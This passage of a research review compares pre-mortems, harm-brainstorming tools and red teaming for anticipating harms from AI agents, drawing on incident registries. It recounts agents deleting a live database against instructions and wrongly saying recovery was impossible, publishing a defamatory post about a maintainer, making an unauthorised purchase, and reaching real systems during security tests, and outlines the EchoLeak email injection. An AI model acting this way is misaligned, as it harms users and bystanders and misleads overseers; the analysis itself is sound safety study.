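Much of the later research measures how confident people feel about a plan. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, which Collins summarizes, 178 university students, split into five groups, assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When students then proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

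Veinott and her colleagues credited the drop to the certainty of the failure and to the focus on reasons for it. A smaller experiment helps to separate these explanations. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed in confidence from those who did the unrelated task. Imagining success also involves looking back on an outcome as certain, so certainty and hindsight apparently don't lower confidence unless the imagined outcome is failure. The same may not be true of the number of reasons people give.

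Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident. A clinic whose agent is safe, for example, would gain nothing from worrying more about it. Neither experiment tested whether the plan would work.

These experiments also provide little evidence on whether pre-mortems make it safer to dissent. The students presumably had little stake in the plan they were judging, so they had less reason to keep quiet than a receptionist has in front of her manager. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did it in a group, but with so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

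### Reasons, fouls and a torpedo

Other experiments at Michigan Tech measured what people did or wrote. In one, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with little time to plan. They used a short pre-mortem for half the exercises and their standard plan review for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. This is better evidence than a confidence rating because it concerns performance. But the cadets anticipated their own mistakes in a task they were about to do, whereas the clinic would have to anticipate what hundreds of patients will do over a year.

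Two further experiments compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case method, which also directs attention to things going badly. Among 72 people working individually, the two methods produced no significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions. Among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the answers were distributed differently across categories depending on the method. This result is more promising for coverage, because a team that used both methods might find a wider range of problems than a team that used either one twice.

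None of these experiments checked whether the reasons were right. The closest test so far is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, as Collins describes it. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

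The scenario came from a real project. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and checked them against unexpected problems that had occurred in the project. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both measures, and they were better at identifying the problems that had occurred.

This evidence comes much closer than the 1989 study to supporting the claim that pre-mortems improve foresight. It is still limited to one scenario and, given the size of the teams, at most about 25 teams. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation that compares the same two methods, reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests.

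Practitioners have been more enthusiastic. EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, reviewed 39 pre-mortems that project teams had held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that the technique had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. The review draws on real projects, but the people who wrote it were already recommending the method.

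### Finding a problem and acting on it

A longer list of risks does not necessarily change the plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long video game project. In early pre-mortems, the teams named an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to address them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching paths, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. At the clinic, the equivalent would be to list wrongful fees as a danger and then launch the agent with its power to charge cards unchanged.

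*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) may offer part of the explanation. In four studies, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less overconfident, especially compared with people who imagined doing well. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

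These people were explaining their own failures alone, and a team may behave differently. Still, the clinic's staff could fill their list with careless patients, internet outages and hackers while leaving out their own decision to let the agent charge cards. Listing outside causes can be useful, though. Bettin and colleagues' team also listed outages it could not prevent, and decided that the tablet should tell borrowers when a problem was temporary and not their fault.

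### From project plans to AI agents

No one appears to have published a trial of a pre-mortem on an AI agent, though some papers recommend the method. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), for example, suggests pre-mortems as a way to plan for the worst outcomes of using AI, and notes that US defence and intelligence agencies already use wargames for similar purposes.

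Dorton, Ministero and colleagues (2023) make a fuller argument in *Foresight for ethical AI*, using the example of predictive policing, in which software suggests where crimes will happen or who will commit them. They list four factors behind the harm this software has caused and match three to risks that earlier pre-mortems had identified in other systems. For example, they match police officers' lack of skill at entering data to a pre-mortem in which Bettin and colleagues' team questioned its assumptions about users' skills.

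The matches are loose, and Dorton and colleagues already knew what had gone wrong when they looked for matches. The factor they could not match to a pre-mortem is arguably the most serious. The software gave biased data a false appearance of objectivity, which made its predictions self-fulfilling. They recommend wargames for that problem instead. They believe that pre-mortems and related methods can reveal a reasonable, though not exhaustive, set of harms. They leave open whether a pre-mortem can focus on ethical harms instead of general project risks.

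That is a difficulty for the clinic, because its agent could harm people without failing as a project. If the calendar is full and few patients miss appointments, the manager will call the agent a success even if people who book by telephone wait twice as long. Staff explaining why the project failed may never think of those callers. The leader could instead announce that the agent met all its targets and that patients were worse off, but this version would need to be tested separately.

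A clinic short of time might ask a language model to list the reasons a project could fail. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models predict which factual questions would divide a set of forecasts, for example about basketball games. The predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. This is a mild reason for caution, but explaining why a project might fail is a different task, and the result does not show that a model would do it badly.

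The experiments on people have similar limits. They mostly measured confidence, the number of reasons participants gave, or performance on a short task, and none involved an AI agent. They give the clinic reason to expect a more cautious team and perhaps a longer list of problems, but not to assume the list is accurate.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, applied two methods other than pre-mortems to a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs and compared the predicted hazards with risks identified by looking back. The booking clinic could run a similar test by sealing its pre-mortem list on the day the agent starts work and comparing it with the complaints a year later.

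## Do structured exercises make people name more and different harms?

The pre-mortem experiments counted the reasons people gave for a plan's failure, but none of the plans involved an AI agent. Three other studies had people name harms that an AI system could cause, then counted and sorted the answers. These studies come closer to measuring coverage, although a count of named harms does not show how many of them could happen.

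### More harms after using Farsight

In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts for a language model. Farsight displays news reports about AI incidents related to the user's prompt. A language model then suggests how people might use the application, whom each use could affect and how those people might be harmed. Users can edit the suggestions in a branching diagram and ask for more. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram.

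The participants were 42 Google employees, including software engineers and product managers. Each had a separate session with three tasks:

1. For up to ten minutes, they named harms that an email summarizer could cause, without any help.
2. For up to 25 minutes, they looked for harms from software that detects toxic text. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used Farsight Lite and 14 used a written guide.
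3. For up to ten minutes, they named harms that an article summarizer could cause, again without help.

The guide combined Microsoft's advice on thinking through harms with a list of 20 kinds of harm that the researcher Renee Shelby and others had compiled.

People who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the third task than in the first. Those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and the guide group named 0.14 fewer. The third task involved a different application and no tool, so participants could not copy the software's suggestions. Practice is also unlikely to explain the gains, because the guide group practiced as much and did not improve.

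However, the guide may have been a weak comparison. Three people in the guide group named noticeably fewer harms the second time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that working through the guide had tired them. The researchers also tested whether each group's change differed from zero, but not whether the groups differed from one another, so the gains have firmer statistical support than Farsight's advantage over the guide.

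In a fourth task, 28 of the participants tried a second tool on a maths tutoring app. They listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This result is weaker evidence of what people could imagine themselves, because their lists included harms that the language model wrote and they only accepted.

To assess the quality of the extra harms, Wang and colleagues had seven people with experience in responsible AI rate all 989 harms from the study. Four of them co-wrote the paper. Three raters scored each harm from 1 to 4 for likelihood and for severity, without knowing which tool the participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly between the first and third tasks in any group.

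The raters hardly agreed with one another, though. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored the likelihood of this harm 1, 4 and 3, and its severity 1, 3 and 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real drop in quality. The study is good evidence that people named more harms, but weak evidence that the additional harms were as likely or as serious as the rest.

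A team's gain can also be smaller than the sum of its members' gains. If 14 people each think of the same three extra harms, their combined list grows by only three.

### From malfunctions to people

Participants thought aloud, so Wang and colleagues could compare how they approached the first and third tasks. At first, most began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary, an invented fact or insecure storage. After using any of the three tools, more of them began with who might use the application and why. They also gave more thought to high-stakes uses, such as medicine and law, and to people who never use the application but could be harmed by it.

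Farsight had the strongest effect on attention to these indirect stakeholders and to what the researchers call cascading harms. A cascading harm follows from another harm, or occurs even though the system works as intended, as when students use a summarizer to cheat on homework. Farsight sometimes suggested that an employer might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants and reject some unfairly. One participant reasoned that the detector would misjudge under-represented groups more often and so undermine the company's efforts to hire a diverse workforce. Another added that the company could eventually lose money by turning away qualified people.

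The guide group also changed its approach, even though the number of harms it named did not change. The guide prompted people to think about high-stakes uses and indirect stakeholders slightly more than Farsight Lite did. A team that only counted harms would have concluded that the guide had no effect.

At the clinic, someone who starts from malfunctions might worry that the agent will match a message to the wrong patient. Starting from uses, they might instead picture a 16-year-old who emails to book an appointment about contraception. The agent does what the clinic set it up to do and sends the confirmation to the address on file, which is her mother's, and the girl stops going to the doctor.

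This change of approach is the study's best reason to expect an exercise to add something to red teaming. But both versions of Farsight also made people think more about deliberate misuse by scammers and hackers, which red teamers already consider. Some of the extra harms may therefore be ones a red team would have found.

Participants also disagreed about what counts as a harm. The software suggested that students without the maths app might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was important, while others objected to counting harm to people who do not use the product. The number of harms a person lists therefore depends partly on how broadly they define harm. All participants worked for one company and did the third task immediately after using the tool, so the effect may not last or extend to other people.

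### Stories and simulated experts

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the kinds of harm people named. They recruited 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, and assigned 15 to each of three conditions. Everyone began with a tutorial of about 15 minutes on model cards, which are short documents that describe an AI system's purpose and limitations. Participants later filled in part of a model card for a health AI system, describing at least two good uses and two bad ones. One of the systems infers a person's stress and mood from video of their face.

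The control group filled in the model card right after the tutorial. A "story-only" group first read two short stories about the system, one where it helped someone and one where it caused harm. A third group explored such stories in a 15-minute online conversation before filling in the card.

In this conversation, a language model played a moderator and experts, such as a doctor and a research scientist, and participants could question them or give their own opinions. The researchers call it a "red-team discussion", but nobody attacked a system. The study therefore tests an anticipatory method, and its results are not evidence about red teaming in the usual sense.

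Two people sorted the harms in the model cards into types from Shelby's list. The totals and shares below come from adding up the study's published counts.

| | Control | Story-only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

The stories hardly changed how many harms people named, but the harms became much more varied. In all three groups, the most common types were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and privacy violations. These three types made up most of the control group's answers but less than half of the discussion group's. Only the discussion group mentioned economic loss, cultural harms or violence that technology makes easier.

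### What entropy measures

Entropy summarizes how evenly a set of answers is spread across types. If *p*ᵢ is the share of harms that belong to type *i*, then the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The sum runs over every type that someone named. *H* is 0 if all the harms are of one type and reaches its maximum of log₂ 17, or about 4.09, if they are spread equally across 17 types. Raising 2 to the power of *H* gives a number that is easier to interpret, the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy. This number is 5 for the control group, about 8 for the story-only group and 13 for the discussion group.

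The entropy formula ignores whether a harm is plausible. Suppose two teams each name eight harms that the clinic's agent could cause. One team names four ways for patients to lose money and four ways for them to lose appointments, so its entropy is 1. The other team names one harm in each of eight types and scores 3. If all of the first team's harms later occur and only one of the second team's does, the scores don't change. Someone who picked at random from the 17 types of harm would, with enough picks, score close to the maximum.

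Entropy can fall when someone has a good new idea. If lost appointments are already the most common type of harm on a team's list, adding another way to lose one makes the list less even, however surprising the new harm is. Zhao and colleagues treat breadth as a sign of how widely people reflected and do not claim that all the harms are equally plausible.

The figures are also less certain than they look. Four of the discussion group's 17 types were mentioned only once each, and the two coders agreed moderately on harms, with a kappa of 0.44. Other coders might have counted fewer types. The study's appendix lists 21 types, four more than its results, and the maximum entropy for 21 types would be 4.39.

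The study reports highly significant differences between groups, but its test provides little evidence that a new group of participants would show the same differences. One *t* statistic, which compares a difference with the amount of random variation, is about 686. With 45 participants, a value that large almost certainly reflects how many times the researchers resampled their data by computer.

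### New ideas or borrowed ones

Some of the variety may have come directly from the stories. The researchers had a language model write scenarios about unfair or stereotyped predictions and about systems that ignore people's social or cultural circumstances. People who only read the stories named stereotyping seven times, compared with twice in the control group. They named the erasure of social groups four times, and the control group never did. The stories may have led readers to think more widely, or readers may have repeated what they had just read about the same system. Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by changing the application between tasks.

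Discussion sessions also lasted longer than control sessions (45 to 55 minutes, compared with 30 to 45), so some of the variety could come from having more time to think about the system. A control group that spent the extra time simply thinking, or talking about something neutral, would help separate these explanations.

If a team wants a broader list, it may not matter whether participants invented a harm or picked it up from a story, but it matters more when choosing a method. If the stories supplied most of the new types, the clinic could give its staff Shelby's list of harms instead of spending time writing stories. The written guide in the Farsight experiment contained such a list and did not increase the number of harms people named, but the experiment did not measure how many types of harm they covered.

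Zhao and colleagues also ran the study on 150 simulated people, with a language model answering as each one. Entropy again rose with each condition, from 1.84 to 2.21 to 3.16. This is a useful check on how a language model responds to stories, but it adds little to the evidence about people.

### Experts, laypeople and simulated participants

The Futures Wheel is an older forecasting exercise. Participants write a development in the centre of a page, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same about each answer. For the clinic, someone might write that the agent handles most bookings by email, so the clinic closes a telephone line. In the next round, they might add that some older patients stop calling and go to the hospital's emergency department instead.

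Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used the exercise to compare different kinds of participant. They looked for systemic risks, meaning far-reaching effects on such things as public health, fundamental rights or society at large. They chose four technologies:

- a companion chatbot
- a soft toy that answers children's science questions
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
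- an app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying

The human participants, 42 experts in relevant fields and 42 laypeople, each worked alone. Eighteen people in each group could ask an AI for suggestions. The researchers also had a language model play six participants whose attitudes to AI ranged from alarmed to enthusiastic, and repeated this 30 times for each technology. The paper calls the simulated participants agents, but they only answered prompts, without using tools or accounts.

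Another 290 experts rated the risks without knowing where they came from. Of these, 170 rated the simulated participants' risks and 120 rated those from people.

| | Simulated participants | People |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct risks per technology | 27 to 47 in an average run | Without AI help, 7 to 17 from experts and 14 to 20 from laypeople |
| Share that raters considered systemic | About 93% | Without AI help, half or less in most groups |
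| Likelihood | 3.57 to 3.84 out of 5 | Generally higher |
| Novelty | 2.64 to 2.99 out of 5 | Mostly between 1 and 2.3 |

The simulated participants listed more risks, and broader ones. Raters found these risks somewhat more novel but less likely, though the novelty scores were still below the middle of the scale. Different panels rated the two sets, so some of the differences in ratings may reflect how strict each panel was.

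AI suggestions helped experts more than laypeople. Experts who could ask for suggestions named 23 to 32 risks per technology, far more than experts who worked without them. Laypeople who could ask for them named 13 to 23, which is close to their range without AI. It is less clear whether the suggestions raised the share of risks that were systemic, because the paper gives the lowest share for AI-assisted groups as 43% in one place and 24% in another.

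A systemic risk can still be too vague to be useful. One simulated participant, for example, predicted that "judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation". Fröhling and colleagues interviewed seven senior specialists, who considered only about three quarters of the simulated risks systemic. One dismissed data breaches as a risk of "anything with AI", and another doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

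The specialists added 19 risks they thought the lists lacked, and several were much more concrete than those already listed. A child might tell the toy that someone is hurting them, and the message might never reach a school or the police. Children might grieve for a toy when its maker discontinues it. The specialists also mentioned electronic waste, whereas the simulated participants had named no environmental risks. A toy company could immediately decide how the toy should respond to a child's disclosure, but it could do little about a worldwide overload of the courts.

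Every participant in this study used the Futures Wheel, so the study cannot show whether the exercise leads people to name more harms than they would without it. It does suggest that the choice of participants matters. A clinic that ran the exercise entirely with a language model would probably get a long list of effects on the health system, but it might still need a receptionist to identify the problem with the teenager's confirmation email.

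### Choosing from a list

A larger study offers less evidence about coverage. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) had 251 students attend an hour-long lecture on bias in AI and then read short scenarios about a biased system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. Each scenario focused on one affected party, such as a patient or the system's developer. The students chose up to two harms to that party from a fixed list, and GPT-4 answered the same questions.

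The answers depended heavily on the setting. For patients, the most common choice was damage to health and well-being, selected by 47% to 80% of respondents depending on the type of bias. For job applicants, lost opportunities were the most prominent harm. The study was mainly meant to link particular biases to particular harms, but its evidence for those links is weak. The choice of harms clearly varied with the type of bias in only one of eight combinations of setting and affected party. Four more combinations met a looser statistical threshold that the researchers describe as exploratory.

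Tantalaki and colleagues had no comparison group, and their students chose harms from a list, so they could not name any that were missing from it. The researchers had also removed harms to society as a whole, because these are hard to trace to a particular design decision. The study therefore cannot show whether an exercise widens the range of harms people think of, though the method could help a team that already knows about a flaw consider who might suffer from it.

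The list in this study came from Shelby and her colleagues, as did the list in the Farsight guide and the types that Zhao and colleagues counted. Much of the evidence about "different kinds" of harm therefore relies on one classification. It covers social harms well but was not designed for agents. An agent that deletes the wrong appointment and one that fills every gap in a doctor's day might both count as a "loss of service", although the clinic would need quite different fixes for the two problems.

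### The missing comparison with red teaming

The experiments provide reasonable evidence that structured exercises lead participants to list harms they would not have listed otherwise. Each exercise or tool that researchers compared with an alternative changed the number of harms people named, the kinds they considered, or both. The groups were small, but the results were consistent across different tools, participants and measures.

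None of the three main studies compared its participants to a red team testing a working system. Wang and colleagues compared participants to themselves working earlier without help, and to users of a written guide. Zhao and colleagues compared them to people who had seen no story, and Fröhling and colleagues compared people to a language model. The systems were mostly summarizers, monitors and conversational products, not agents that act through a user's accounts.

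This gap matters because an unaided person with ten minutes and a blank page is a much weaker baseline than a red team. The testers in *Agents of Chaos* had two weeks with live agents, which behaved in ways they didn't expect. An exercise could double the number of harms an engineer names and still add nothing to a red team's report if the testers would have found the same problems. Complete overlap is unlikely because the exercises increased attention to bystanders and cascading harms, but none of these studies measured the overlap.

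The clinic could measure this by giving three groups the same number of hours. A red team would attack a copy of the agent, while receptionists and patients would hold a workshop using only a description of it. The third group would read reports of past incidents and use them to list possible harms, to see whether this is an easier way to get the same ideas. The Farsight experiment offers only a hint, because it did not test its incident reports separately. Participants rated the reports as less useful than Farsight's other features, partly because some had little to do with their application.

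People who did not know which group had named each harm would then merge the three lists and remove duplicates. Suppose the red team names 20 harms and the workshop group names 35, with 12 on both lists. The workshop group has then named 23 harms that the red team missed, and the red team has named 8 that the workshop group missed. If the group that read incident reports also named 15 of those 23, only the workshop group named the other 8. The clinic would still have to check whether this agent could cause those last 8.

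## Did the agent harms on record need an attacker?

Many agent harms on record did not need an attacker. Public records include dozens of cases in which an agent deleted data, spent money or published something damaging during an ordinary task. It is much harder to estimate what share of all harm these cases make up, because the estimate depends on which events people report and how researchers count them.

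### 487 records

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, incident databases, press reports and legal records. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records, each with a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. The events became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The table groups the events by how they came to light.

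| How the event came to light | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 87 of the 184 records that involve realized harm (47%), nobody had attacked the system. Of the 92 failures without an adversary, 87 harmed a real party, compared with 5 of the 285 reported flaws and demonstrations.

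That share is less relevant to software agents than it looks, because the registry also covers physical machines that act autonomously without generative AI. Its published counts imply that all 44 records of such machines are failures without an adversary. Excluding these 44 records, along with cases in which the AI was only a target or a person acted on its output, leaves 81 cases of realized harm, of which 34 (42%) had no adversary.

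Another count gives a much higher share of harms with no attacker. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 in which an action the agent chose led to the harm or the attacker's success. Seventy-two of these were incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Of those 72, 62 (86%) had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on released products were prompt injections.

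Language models assigned the labels in this study. When another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, it agreed in 66 of them about whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disagreements were mistakes in the same direction, 56 of the 72 cases would have had no attacker.

The two counts differ partly because they follow different rules. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner and count ten attack campaigns separately, whereas the registry includes misuse and malicious software components. Under either set of rules, a team that only simulated attacks would miss much of the harm already on record.

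### What the records leave out

Failures without an adversary tend to become public only after they have done damage. A researcher who breaks an agent has a reason to publish the result before anyone gets hurt, but someone whose agent nearly deletes a folder usually has no reason to report it. A figure like 87 out of 92 is therefore almost inevitable. Kumar and colleagues warn that their proportions are not failure rates, because the registry does not cover all agents in use and people seldom report safeguards that worked.

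The low figure for reported flaws, 5 out of 285, is also hard to interpret, because a company that learns of a flaw may fix it before criminals can use it. In that case, the absence of harm is a success for red teaming. The figure therefore cannot show that red teamers look for unimportant problems.

Slow harms that affect many people a little are probably missing from the registry because they rarely produce an event that anyone can date and report. If patients who telephone the clinic start waiting a week longer than those who email, no journalist is likely to hear about it. Smaller costs also go unrecorded, such as the unexpected bills that OpenClaw users described on Reddit. The registry also excludes audits of biased outputs and older kinds of software that decide eligibility. Incident records can therefore do little to confirm or refute supporters' claim that the greatest advantage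 of anticipatory methods is in finding slow, widespread harms.

Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, which sells agent-security products and may benefit if existing tests look inadequate. They acknowledge the conflict of interest. The registry relies heavily on a few publishers, and one independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. A second person checked every record but could see the original labels, so the check does not show whether two people working separately would have classified the events the same way.

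### 1,054 tests, all of them attacks

To find out what an existing test leaves out, Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with *InjecAgent* (2024), a set of automated tests for agents that use tools. It pairs each of 17 ordinary tasks, such as reading reviews on the telehealth service Teladoc, with each of 62 malicious instructions. Thirty of the instructions aim to cause direct harm and 32 to steal data. All 1,054 resulting cases are indirect prompt injections.

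The registry lists twelve "attack surfaces", which are the kinds of system or component involved in an event. Kumar and colleagues matched each of the 17 tasks to the nearest surface. Seven tasks matched enterprise assistants, seven matched browser agents and three matched coding agents. None matched the other nine surfaces, which include memory stores and multi-agent systems.

The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of coverage. Writing 100 more malicious instructions would add 1,700 cases but no new surface, and every case would still have an attacker. The matching involved judgement, because *InjecAgent* runs all its cases in one generic test program rather than in real products.

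One benchmark from 2024 doesn't represent all red teaming. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes later benchmarks with more tools, more kinds of attack and realistic web sessions, although these also concentrate on attacks. Human red teams with an open brief can look beyond attacks, as *Agents of Chaos* showed, and some researchers now test agents using only harmless inputs, as in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026). The audit is good evidence that one widely known kind of test has a gap, but a red team can choose to fill it.

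### What people could see, stop or undo

Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied what the people involved in agent failures were able to do about them. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched these for agent products, an "agentic" tag and words in titles, and found 950 candidates. They then checked the sources and rejected 255, for example because the system was not an agent or had caused no harm, which left 695 incidents.

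In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed about 230 relevant cases in all. Those 23 fitted the existing categories, so a wider search might have changed the counts more than the categories.

Two researchers drafted the categories from 200 incidents and revised them with colleagues in more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well (kappa of 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy). They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead. One incident can involve several failure modes.

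| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear source of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility of the agent's actions | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Agent exceeds what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
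| | Attempt to stop or take over fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Permissions extend beyond their purpose | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |

The taxonomy does not separate attacks from other failures, so it gives no third estimate of how many harms needed an attacker. It does show that the same weakness can matter with or without one. In one incident, a coding agent doing a routine task deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an attacker tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. Both fall under "no time to intervene", and requiring a person's approval might have prevented either.

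Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that benchmarks and incident records both miss this interaction between people and agents. Benchmarks usually fix the user's role and score the model's behaviour, so they cannot show whether a real user would have noticed a problem in time. The two incident collections describe the system and the harm, but do not record how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. The researchers suggest that teams planning an agent consider, for each failure mode:

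- what the user knows about the agent's authority
- what the user can see while it works
- what limits the user can set beforehand
- how long the user has before an action takes effect
- whether anyone can undo the action
- what the agent carries over into its next task

At the clinic, the fourth item on the checklist would quickly expose a problem, because the agent charges a patient's card immediately but the receptionists don't read about it until the end of the day. A team could find this without staging an attack or writing a story about the future. A checklist based on past incidents is therefore a serious alternative to a workshop, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether teams that use their checklist find more problems.

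### Three agents that nobody is known to have attacked

Individual incidents can show which method's usual questions point toward a harm, but this judgment relies on hindsight. Once a database is lost, it is easy to think of the question that would have exposed the risk, but a team that asked it beforehand would also have come up with many harms that never occurred.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the agent had been told not to change anything. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. The AI Incident Database lists Lemkin and the database's users among the people harmed.

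The likely cause was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the situation with invented data, so that an agent would wipe the live records if it ran the website's tests to check its own repair. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their attempts, but in none of the 15 attempts where the tests used a temporary database. The researchers had to fill in details missing from public reports, so the results support this explanation of what happened to Lemkin but don't prove it.

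A pre-mortem suits this case well. If a leader had asked the team to imagine that the live database was gone, they would probably have mentioned shared access and backups fairly soon. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced fixes in both areas, including separate databases and better recovery. A red team posing as outside attackers would have had little reason to run the website's tests, but a tester doing ordinary development work could have caused the same deletion.

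The next case harmed someone who had never used the agent. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him calling the rejection routine, because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

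The agent's anonymous operator later denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The operator said they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment on its code. The file that defined the agent's personality also included the instruction "Don't stand down". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Even a well-documented incident can therefore be hard to classify as a no-adversary failure.

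Designers using value sensitive design look for indirect stakeholders, so they would have had a reason to consider people like Shambaugh. A design fiction about a maintainer who rejects an agent's work might have raised the same concern. Red teamers could then have rejected the agent's code and watched what it published. The testers in *Agents of Chaos*, a study from the same month, got an agent to send a defamatory message, but only by deliberately provoking it.

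The third agent only cost its user money. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had given it his grocery service logins, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator placed an order instead of reporting what it found. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the amount as $31.43.

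Designers concerned with consent would have seen the danger of an agent turning a search into a purchase. OpenAI had evidently seen it too, because Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything. The company told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It took a running agent to reveal that this safeguard sometimes failed. Testers could have discovered the failure by making many ordinary shopping requests.

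### An attack with no known victim and a test with several

EchoLeak did require an attacker. In 2025, Aim Security showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, retrieve an organization's internal data and send it to the attacker without the user clicking on anything in the email. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this a "real-world" exploit in its title, but Kumar and colleagues count it as a demonstrated failure because nobody has documented harm to a customer. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

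Anticipatory ethicists could have warned that an assistant which reads strangers' messages alongside private files might leak those files. Red teaming has its clearest advantage in cases like this, because the ethicists could not have told Microsoft which combination of email, retrieval and outgoing request would leak them.

The Claude incidents are harder to classify. During security tests, Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models gained access to the systems of three real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on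 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

No outsider had attacked the models, but the testers had instructed them to attack something, so the incidents are hard to classify as either attacks or accidents. A pre-mortem could plausibly have found the open connection if its leader had asked the team to imagine that the test had damaged a real company. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A red team focused on the model might never have examined the test environment.

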